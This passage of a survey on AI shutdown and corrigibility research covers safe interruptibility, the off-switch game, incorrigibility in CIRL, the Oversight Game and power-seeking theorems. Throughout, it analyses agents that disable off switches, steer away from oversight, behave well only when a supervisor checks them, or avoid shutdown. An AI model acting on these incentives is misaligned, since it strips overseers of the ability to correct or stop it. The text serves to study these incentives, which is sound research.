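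1. An override changes which action the agent carries out. It does not change the reward or the next state that follow from a given action in a given state.
2. Q-learning credits the result to the action that the agent carried out, whoever chose it.
3. For the value of the next state, it uses the best available action, whether or not the agent will get to take it.
4. Neither θ nor the interruption policy therefore appears in the target. Interruptions affect only how often the algorithm updates each entry.
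5. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the table converges to the same values as it would without interruptions.

In the two-room example, the target for action a in the first room settles at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 even if somebody interrupts the agent on almost every visit to the second room, so the agent still prefers a.

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, differs at the third step. It uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next, including any action forced by an interruption. As θ approaches 1, the next action after entering the second room is almost always the forced b, which is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The entry for a in the first room therefore settles at no more than 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. This is below 1.8, so Sarsa learns to avoid the second room.

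Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a variant called Safe Sarsa. When it updates the table, it draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if the agent is about to carry out a different action. They prove that both Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the stronger sense. The proofs assume finitely many states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and update steps that shrink at a suitable rate.

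### A button that must sometimes fail

If an interruption always takes effect in some state, the agent may never learn what its other actions would do there. The proof therefore limits how quickly the agent may stop exploring and how quickly θ may rise. Suppose that on its nth visit to a state the agent picks a random action with probability c/√n, and that θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If there are m actions, the agent tries each one with probability at least cc′/(mn). The sum of these probabilities over all visits is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often.

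With c′ = 1, the agent obeys the button 90% of the time on its hundredth visit to a state and 99% of the time on its ten-thousandth. With c′ = 0.1, it reaches 99% by the hundredth visit, but the guaranteed exploration is ten times rarer. These rates assume an operator who presses the button at every step, and one who pressed it less often would leave the agent more room to explore. But a designer who relies on this proof for states where somebody always presses the button has to accept that the agent will sometimes ignore it. If the agent can finish learning before anyone needs to interrupt it, the designer can avoid this problem by adding the override to the finished policy.

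### An idealised agent

The table-based algorithms need a small, well-behaved world, so Orseau and Armstrong also considered an agent that no real computer could run. It goes through a list of every deterministic world a computer program could describe, picks the first one that fits its history so far, and follows the best policy for that world. It occasionally acts at random for a stretch, which lets it rule out wrong worlds on the list.

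"Safely Interruptible Agents" modifies a design by Lattimore and Hutter so that its stretches of random exploration begin more often, with a probability of roughly 1/(2√t) at step t instead of 1/t. The probability θ that an interruption takes effect can then rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), while infinitely many of these stretches still run without interruption. The paper proves that this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense in every deterministic computable world, and presents it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent will resist being shut down. The example refutes that view as a claim about all such agents, but only with an agent that ignores future interruptions when it plans.

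### Disabling the button and influencing the operator

The result does not cover an agent that knows about its button and plans around it. In the two-room example, such an agent stays in the first room, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is not safely interruptible. An agent may also learn to prevent interruption without knowing about the button. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison consider a kill switch that cuts a trial short. By exploring, an agent could discover that trials last longer and yield more reward after it has locked a door or disabled the operator. They propose moving the agent into a simulation during an interruption, where it continues to collect reward as if it had not been interrupted.

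Safe interruptibility is also a long-run property, so it does not limit how strongly interruptions may bias an agent after a month of training or any other fixed period. The theorem also does not cover permanent shutdown. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) note in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that the model has no shutdown state and that interruptions only force the agent to take particular actions.

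The theorem rules out one motive for manipulating the operator, because the values the agent learns include no loss from interruptions. The agent could still learn to deceive the operator if doing so earned reward in some other way. It also would not prepare for an interruption it could foresee. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a robot that someone stops at 2 a.m. every night and that should put its work in order first.

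News coverage in June 2016 was mostly about an off switch. Newsweek reported that the researchers had proposed "the idea of an off switch". The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) described research into "ensuring that humans will always stay in charge of machines", and TechRadar's *Don't panic* joked about winding down a robot army. The phrase "big red button" came from the paper's abstract, but the paper assumes the button exists and studies its effect on learning. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) was closer to the theorem, describing a method for repeatedly interrupting learning agents without the agents learning about the interruptions. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* warned that the method would work only in very specific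 scenarios.

### Several learners at once

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) called the red-button description misleading because installing a kill switch is not technically difficult. Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for speed and loses a little for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops braking. When it snows, he is afraid to brake even though his brakes still work. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not prevent this.

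With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the requirement of optimality with dynamic safe interruptibility. This requires that agents never stop exploring and that, given the current tables, state and action, no single update to an agent's table depends on θ. Q-learning meets this definition if every agent can see what all the others do. If each agent sees only its own actions, Q-learning fails even in a game where two agents receive a reward of 1 when they both choose 0 or both choose 1. If interruptions force the second agent to choose 1, the first finds that choosing 0 rarely earns the reward, but it cannot tell that interruptions are the reason.

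El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the property by telling every agent when an interruption has happened anywhere in the system and discarding those steps from the learning data. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted histories is likely to introduce bias. If, for example, people interrupted the agent only when it reached one particular state, that state would appear unreachable in the remaining data. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that, once the state and action are known, interruptions do not depend on what happens next. It applies only to agents that store what they learn in tables, as a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS objected, and El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work. Even in their setting, interruptions may influence which of several stable outcomes the agents settle on.

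### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the question into a test for neural-network agents. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the paper's off-switch environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. The route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button. This gives the highest average reward, but the designers want the agent to leave the button alone.

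Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's results predicted. During an interruption, however, the agent might propose moving left while the environment made it move up into a wall. Leike and colleagues therefore had to change Rainbow so that it learned from the "up" it carried out instead of the "left" it had proposed. Without this change, the table would record that moving left gets the agent stuck, and the second step of the Q-learning argument would fail.

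A later method, *Parenting* (2019), had a human "parent" choose between clips of the agent's behaviour. After 50 queries, the agent did not press the button in any of 100 trials. The parent supplied the missing preference, since the method assumes that a parent would never favour a clip of the agent avoiding interruption.

### Why algorithms respond differently

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning it can learn about another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not predict the result. Their model takes an ordinary learning problem and adds a rule that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The rule can represent a human override,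 a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it run.

How an algorithm responds to having its actions modified depends on the equation it ends up solving. Q-learning solves the problem as it would be without modifications. Virtual Sarsa does too, even though it is on-policy, because it draws the next action from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually occurs, so it accounts for modifications in later steps but not in the current one. This gives it an incentive to steer towards states with less oversight. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep what scores well, take every modification into account. They can also favour policies that merely look acceptable to a supervisor.

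Langlois and Everitt tested this with a task that an agent can perform in simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, and the agent receives a penalty of 3. One time in ten, the agent gets the setting it did not choose. The average rewards below follow from these numbers. The last two columns come from versions of two gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, the off-switch environment and one where drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic.

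| Algorithm | Behaviour in the supervised task | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits in both settings | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits in both settings | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits in both settings | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

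An agent that chose reality and did the task properly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor repeatedly catches them and can see that the reward function has a flaw.

The whisky column shows the drawback of ignoring modifications, since an algorithm that ignores its off switch also ignores damage to itself. The designer can treat the two differently by recording the action the agent proposed when whisky changes it, and the action the agent carried out when the off switch changes it. Q-learning would then avoid the whisky and still leave the switch alone. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state and not in others, which rules out a supervisor who checks how the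 agent would behave elsewhere.

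## 2016 to 2025: Agents that defer because they are unsure

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist its off button, and a Q-learning agent ignores future interruptions when it estimates the value of its actions. Neither has a reason to want the button to work. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, describes a robot that has one. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. If the human moves to switch it off, that is evidence that its plan was bad for her, so the robot can do better by letting her decide.

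### The game and its theorem

The robot has one action in mind and moves first. It can:

- act without giving the human a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the off switch;
- defer, by telling her what it would like to do and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

Switching off is worth 0 to the human, whoever does it. The action is worth U to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows U but cannot simply write down the utility function behind it. The robot has only a belief about U, meaning a probability for each value that U might have. Its payoff is the same as hers:

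| Robot's move | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and switches the robot off if U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse, on average, than either of the other moves. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. The argument has four steps:

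1. If U is positive, the human allows the action. Deferring then gives U, the same as acting and more than switching off.
2. If U is negative, the human switches the robot off. Deferring then gives 0, the same as switching off and more than acting.
3. Deferring therefore gives the larger of U and 0 in every case, so its average cannot be lower than the average for acting or the 0 for switching off. In symbols, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).
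4. If both signs are possible, deferring beats acting in the negative cases and beats switching off in the positive ones, so its average is higher than either.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1), and deferring to a human who never errs is worth 10p. A robot with p = 0.6 expects 2 from acting and 6 from deferring. With p = 0.95 it expects 9 from acting and 9.5 from deferring. It defers both times, but the advantage of deferring falls from 4 to 0.5 as it becomes more confident.

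This gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch working, which an indifferent agent lacks. An agent with Armstrong's correction would not give up 1 to repair the corroded wire to its button. The off-switch game does not include repairs, but the same arithmetic applies to them. With p = 0.6, giving up 1 to repair the switch and then deferring is worth 6 − 1 = 5, compared with 2 for acting with the switch broken, so the robot makes the repair. With p = 0.95, the repair would leave it with 8.5 instead of 9, so it does not make the repair.

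The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if the use of the switch depends on U. Suppose a loose connection turns the robot off half the time, whatever U is. Deferring is then worth half as much as acting, so the robot does better to act if it expects U to be positive and to switch itself off if it expects U to be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result that a free observation cannot lower the expected value of a decision. Here the observation is the human's choice, which reveals whether U is positive.

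### A human who makes mistakes

People sometimes misjudge when to press an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

To add mistakes to the worked example, let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then earns 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Its expected utility is

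10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

When p is above one half, the robot's alternative to deferring is to act, which is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p, the chance that acting would be wrong. The robot therefore defers only to a human who errs less often than it would by acting alone. The human's error rate must be below 40% when p = 0.6 and below 5% when p = 0.95. A human who errs 10% of the time keeps control of the robot when p = 0.6, because deferring is worth 5 and acting 2, but loses control when p = 0.95, because deferring is worth 8.5 and acting 9.

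The e in this formula is the robot's estimate, so being careful does not help an operator if the robot believes she is careless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the human's mistakes as more likely when little is at stake, and assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They showed that the advantage of deferring is then

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

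Here π is the probability that the human allows an action, π′ is how fast that probability rises as U rises, and a correction is any choice she makes that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If she allowed good and bad actions equally often, π′ would be zero and the robot would have no reason to ask her.

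Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions about the bell curve and the pattern of mistakes. They showed that, for any belief, the robot's best move can be found from five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the action's average value when it is good and when it is bad, and how often the human judges correctly in each case.

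Whether the robot defers depends heavily on which kind of mistake the human makes. Suppose the robot has p = 0.95 and the human never stops a good action but misses half of the bad ones. Deferring to her is worth 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25, more than the 9 for acting, so the robot defers. If she instead catches every bad action but stops 6% of the good ones, deferring is worth 0.94 × 9.5 = 8.93, so the robot acts without asking. A confident robot will therefore defer to a lax supervisor but not to a slightly overcautious one, even though the overcautious one is probably the better person to have at an emergency switch.

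### Keeping the robot unsure

A designer can make the robot defer by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but the robot may then defer when acting would earn more on average. Suppose the action is good 95% of the time, the human errs 30% of the time, and the designer has the robot believe that p = 0.6. The robot defers because 30% is below its limit of 40%. But deferring earns 10(0.95 − 0.3) = 6.5 on average, and acting would have earned 9.

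Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off when they modelled a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the available evidence. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened the incentive to defer but lowered the value, which fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot with no information about what its customer wants would have no basis for choosing which action to propose.

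The robot's uncertainty also tends to shrink as it learns. The game lasts one round, and the robot can learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. A robot that has watched its owner long enough to reach p = 0.99 will defer only if she errs in fewer than one in a hundred decisions. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The theorem therefore supports a claim about a robot at a particular stage of its learning, and the designer needs further evidence to claim that the robot will still defer a year later.

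### A mistake in the robot's own values

The theorem assumes that the robot's belief about U is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has introduced an error into that belief. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the value-learning framework behind the off-switch game.

In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the human. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. A safe plan is worth 1. One time in ten, the machine's code has a plus sign instead of the minus, and the machine values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human could tell the machine about θ would change its choice.

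The faulty code and the bad value of θ occur together one time in twenty, so the human loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average from this case. She can gain at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 from all the other cases together, so on average she is worse off using the machine, whatever orders she gives. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine treats it as evidence about θ, and there is no value of θ for which it rates stopping above continuing.

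Carey then hard-codes the machine to stop on command. The human can order the safe plan first and shutdown second. A working machine carries out the safe plan, for a payoff of 1. A faulty machine ignores the first order but has to obey the second, for a payoff of 0. The average is 0.9, so using the machine is worthwhile again. But if the faulty machine can bypass the point where the human can order a shutdown, it does, because it expects her to give wrong orders occasionally and can be certain of avoiding shutdown only by never reaching that point.

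Compensating the machine for shutdown fails here much as it did in Holtman's simulations. Even if the compensation equals what the machine would have earned by continuing, the machine takes the detour whenever the detour earns it slightly more, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

### Feature or bug

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether a machine's departures from orders are a feature or a bug of this approach to human control. Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, defended them as a feature in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They proved that if a machine has the correct beliefs about a person's values, its departures from her orders do not harm her on average. For example, if the owner of the robot with p = 0.95 errs 10% of the time, she gets 9 on average when it ignores her and 8.5 when it defers.

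They also proposed a method for handling machines with wrong beliefs. The machine follows orders for a trial period, then checks how well its model would have predicted those orders. If the model did badly, the machine continues to obey from then on.

Carey replies with the example of a machine that cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. The human orders the good action every time. Because the machine's model has a single entry for both actions, it predicts her orders perfectly and passes its own check. After the trial, the machine chooses that entry and carries out the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will never shut down after the trial.

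Milli and colleagues ask when a machine that works properly should follow orders, and their theorem answers that question well. Carey is concerned with an emergency stop, which people use when they think the machine is not working properly. A theorem that assumes correct beliefs offers little assurance then. Carey asks for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the machine even if the rest of its code contains serious errors. He also wants the machine to have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a machine within the CIRL framework, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone.

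Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, distinguishes agents that are unsure of their objectives from agents that treat them as settled. He argues that an agent with a settled goal generally gains from making an override less likely, even if its goal is people's welfare, because it can manage the people who hold the override without hurting anyone. He accepts that the incentive reverses for an unsure agent if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational. Clark's use of "settled" also implies that the agent is confident in its own competence. An agent that knew its goal exactly but doubted its execution could still value being corrected. In the worked example, p would then be the probability that the plan succeeds, and the arithmetic would stay the same.

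### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Stuart Russell, who helped write the original paper, also helped write this one, which shows a limit on the original theorem.

In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

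| | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human knows only the version number. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Always deferring is therefore worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average over all four cases.

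The pair does better if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and defers only when it has the 2.0 code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies earns as much. The best assistant therefore acts in half the cases without giving a perfectly rational human the chance to stop it.

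A general theorem covers the two extreme cases. The assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows, and it never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to what it knows. The original theorem is an instance of the first case. Neither side has to know everything, as long as one of them knows whatever the other does.

One remedy is to have the assistant report what it has seen. This fully solves the file example, because once the human knows which code the assistant has, she can refuse both bad combinations, and always deferring earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But the remedy depends on a full report. Garber and colleagues prove that for any limit on the number of different messages the assistant can send, there is a game in which allowing one more possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost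 never deferring.

Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a second version of the example, her computer may run 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit, she cannot tell 1.0 from 1.1. The pair then does best when the assistant always defers and she agrees only on 2.0, which earns 6/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the pair does better when the assistant runs type A at once and asks only about type B. She then knows that a request means type B, and she refuses only on 1.0. Her refusal prevents the crash without blocking any other run, and the pair earns 8/6 = 4/3. She learns the type from whether the assistant defers, and she needs that information to make full use of the whole number.

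The effect does not depend on such coordination. Garber and colleagues repeat the analysis with a human who infers nothing from the assistant's asking, and giving her more information can still make the assistant defer less. It can even lower the payoff, so an assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed. The vigilance condition in shutdown instructability would rule that out.

Garber and colleagues give a reason to object to an assistant that avoids its off switch only when this maximizes the human's payoff, which is that the payoff function may leave out part of what she wants. A designer who shares this worry can give up some payoff for more deference. In the first example, an assistant that always asks gives up a payoff of 3/4. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this game, using objectives ranked by priority.

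Their model still assumes that asking the human does not reduce the payoff. They report that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game depend on this assumption. In the ±10 example with a flawless human, the robot with p = 0.95 gains only 0.5 by deferring, so it stops asking once a question reduces the payoff by more than 0.5. Real questions take up people's time, and the more often a machine asks, the more likely the lost time is to outweigh the benefit.

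### An agent that does not value the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent that is unsure of people's preferences might not defer. The agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

The first reason concerns the agent's decision rule. Free information cannot hurt an agent that maximizes expected utility, but agents could follow other rules. A reckless robot, for example, might pick whichever option gives the best chance of the top payoff, here 10. If p = 0.6 and the human errs 1% of the time, the robot has a 60% chance of that payoff if it acts and a 0.6 × 0.99 = 59.4% chance if it defers. It therefore acts, although deferring has an expected utility of 5.9 and acting only 2.

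If the human never erred, even this robot would lose nothing by deferring, because the payoff table shows that deferring would do at least as well as the alternatives for every possible value of U. That comparison requires no averaging over U, so the choice of decision theory matters only when the human's answer can be wrong. A defender of the game can reply that engineers should then build agents that maximize expected utility, but this assumes that engineers can control which rule an agent ends up following.

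Neth's second reason applies to expected-utility maximizers too. In the worked example, a robot that is certain it will learn the human's preferences believes that e is 0. But she might approve a plan because she is tired, has misread it, or wants to please a colleague. The robot with p = 0.95 will not wait for her answer if it thinks that her answer fails to reflect her preferences more than one time in twenty.

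### Learning preferences from choices

In all these games, the modeller specifies the robot's initial belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn that belief instead. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player acts on the message. Here the message is a list of the human's past choices. In their example, a cook compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses her comparisons to estimate how much she would like any other amount. It can then make a new recipe at once, defer to her, or do nothing. If it defers, she can switch it off.

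Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues model a human's mistakes as the choices of somebody who wants the worst result. The human in Benavoli and colleagues' example is a cook with bounded rationality, meaning that she chooses sensibly within the limits of her abilities. She has trouble telling similar dishes apart. If the difference in taste equals her limit of discernment, she picks the better dish 84% of the time, and if it is three times as large, she almost always does. Most of her mistakes therefore do little harm, which makes her a better person to defer to than someone who errs equally often on every choice.

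They confirm that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility, and find that the human has no incentive to lie about her preferences. Each choice she reveals makes the robot more useful to her but also reduces its uncertainty, and so its reason to consult her. The uncertainty can shrink quickly. In their example, after 30 comparisons, the robot's best estimate ranks the amounts of butter just as the cook does.

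They also extend the analysis to options that the human cannot compare. A new recipe might be tastier but less healthy than the old one, and she might have no settled way of weighing taste against health. Her decision then could not reveal the sign of a single number U, because no such number exists, so the four-step proof above does not apply. The same difficulty would arise in many more important decisions, such as whether to accept a medical treatment that offers a longer life with more pain.

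*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two machines that each choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for them. The machines may be unsure whether they are in a game where each has a clear best action or one like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends on what the other does. For some beliefs about which game it is in, a machine becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational. A designer therefore cannot assume that the error limit for one machine holds for two.

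### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single decision. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend it to a long series of decisions and account for the demands on human attention. They leave an already trained agent unchanged and add a separate layer that decides at each step whether the agent will "play", which means carrying out its next action, or "ask". At the same time, the human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". The agent's action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees. In that case, she can approve the action, replace it, or shut the agent down.

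Their first guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the switch does not make the human worse off. This depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, whenever one player changes strategy and the other does not, a shared quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's expected value. The simplest case is a game in which both players receive the same reward.

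The human can lose even when the potential rises, because her expected value is the sum of the potential and a private term that can depend on what the agent does. Suppose the agent gains 2 by playing instead of asking, which raises the potential by 2. If the human's private term rises by 0.5 because she has one fewer question to answer, she gains 2.5, but if it falls by 3, she loses 1. Overman and Bayati therefore add a second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, based on the idea that deferring burdens the human.

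Their second guarantee covers games in which both players receive the same reward, with penalties for safety violations, asking and overseeing. In these games, there is a safe pair of strategies that uses the least oversight of any safe pair, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone without making the pair unsafe. Under a mild further condition, a large enough penalty for violations leads to the same result.

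Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. To meet them, the designer has to write down what counts as a violation and how bad it is. This is some of the knowledge about human values that the robot did not need to have in the original game.

In one test, the trained agent took the shortest path across a grid where lava had been added after training. The human did not know the goal and could only pick at random among moves that avoided the lava. The two players still learned to ask and oversee near the lava and to play and trust elsewhere, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. The main test used tasks with software tools, in which an agent might, for example, give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Violations also fell in this test, but a second language model played the human, so the test did not measure how well a person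 would learn when to step in.

The game gives the human no way to intervene when the agent plays. Overman and Bayati chose this to isolate what would lead an agent to ask in settings where forcing it to stop would be impractical or impossible. A designer who meets their conditions can claim that the agent's gains from acting alone do not come at the human's expense, but not that anyone could stop the agent once it had decided to play.

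## 2021 to 2026: Theorems that ordinary agents resist shutdown

Indifferent agents, safely interruptible learners and robots that are unsure of their goals each have a special feature that makes them tolerate an off switch. Other researchers have tried to prove what agents without one will do. Soares and colleagues had shown that an agent will disable its button if it rates shutdown low enough, but not how common such agents would be.

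### Why most reward functions favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version published in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues study reinforcement learning environments with a finite number of states. They keep the states and actions fixed, vary the rewards, and work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Each reward function generates a list of reward functions, one for every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. One action beats another for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many functions favour the first action as favour the second.

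Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A, or in room B. It is designed only to maximize its long-run average reward, and the three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. The same holds for any three different numbers. With 99 rooms instead of two, being off has the highest reward in only 1% of the possible orders.

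Turner and colleagues prove the general version for agents that maximize long-run average reward. For any given state such an agent could settle in, most reward functions make it optimal to settle elsewhere. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent cannot leave it, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of states the agent could settle in. Most reward functions therefore make staying alive optimal, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

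For agents that discount the future, the proof needs a stricter condition. The futures open to the agent after one action must include a copy of the futures open to it after the other, with only the names of the states changed.

The "power" in the title means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it as the reward an agent could obtain from a state by pursuing its goal perfectly, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2. An agent that can go to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

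The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, did not assume optimality and required only that the decision procedure be "retargetable", which roughly means that reassigning the rewards can redirect its choices. Many procedures that are far from optimal meet this condition.

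Neither result gives the probability that a particular agent will avoid shutdown, because the count weights every reassignment of the rewards equally. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad shows how much the results depend on this weighting. He replaces the single off state with a network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has four states in the robot example, there are six resting places, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in two-thirds of the orders, so most reward functions now favour entering it.

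If that conclusion is sound, designers can address the threat by giving agents a Dreamland. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would value each of the four states about as much as it would a single off state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means abandoning the method of counting that produced the original result. Turner and colleagues say that their conclusion is what to expect of an arbitrary reward function when nothing else is known, and that designers usually try to specify a good one.

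### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that fit an agent's training. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were goals that fit this training equally well. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

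Their proof places a trained agent in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else:

1. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice in the new state.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state, meaning one that the agent can keep returning to.
3. Neither state occurred in training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well.
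4. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the other reward repeatedly. If it gives enough weight to the future, the swapped goal makes it avoid shutdown.

Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step it is delayed, so that 1 point per step forever is worth 10. Shutdown gives a reward of 30 once, and a recurrent state where the agent can stay gives 2 per step. Staying is worth 20, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 2 and staying is worth 300, so the agent stays.

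Each recurrent state produces a different swapped goal. With nine recurrent states, for each goal that makes the agent accept shutdown, at least nine make it avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% of the total. With n recurrent states, the proportion is at least n/(n + 1). Krakovna and Kramar turn this proportion into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal at random from those that fit.

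They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that it cannot return from the new state to any state it saw in training, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because the swap can fail without it. If shutdown gives a reward of −5 and every other state gives −1 per step, running forever has a discounted value of −10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the −5 with one of the −1s makes shutdown even more attractive.

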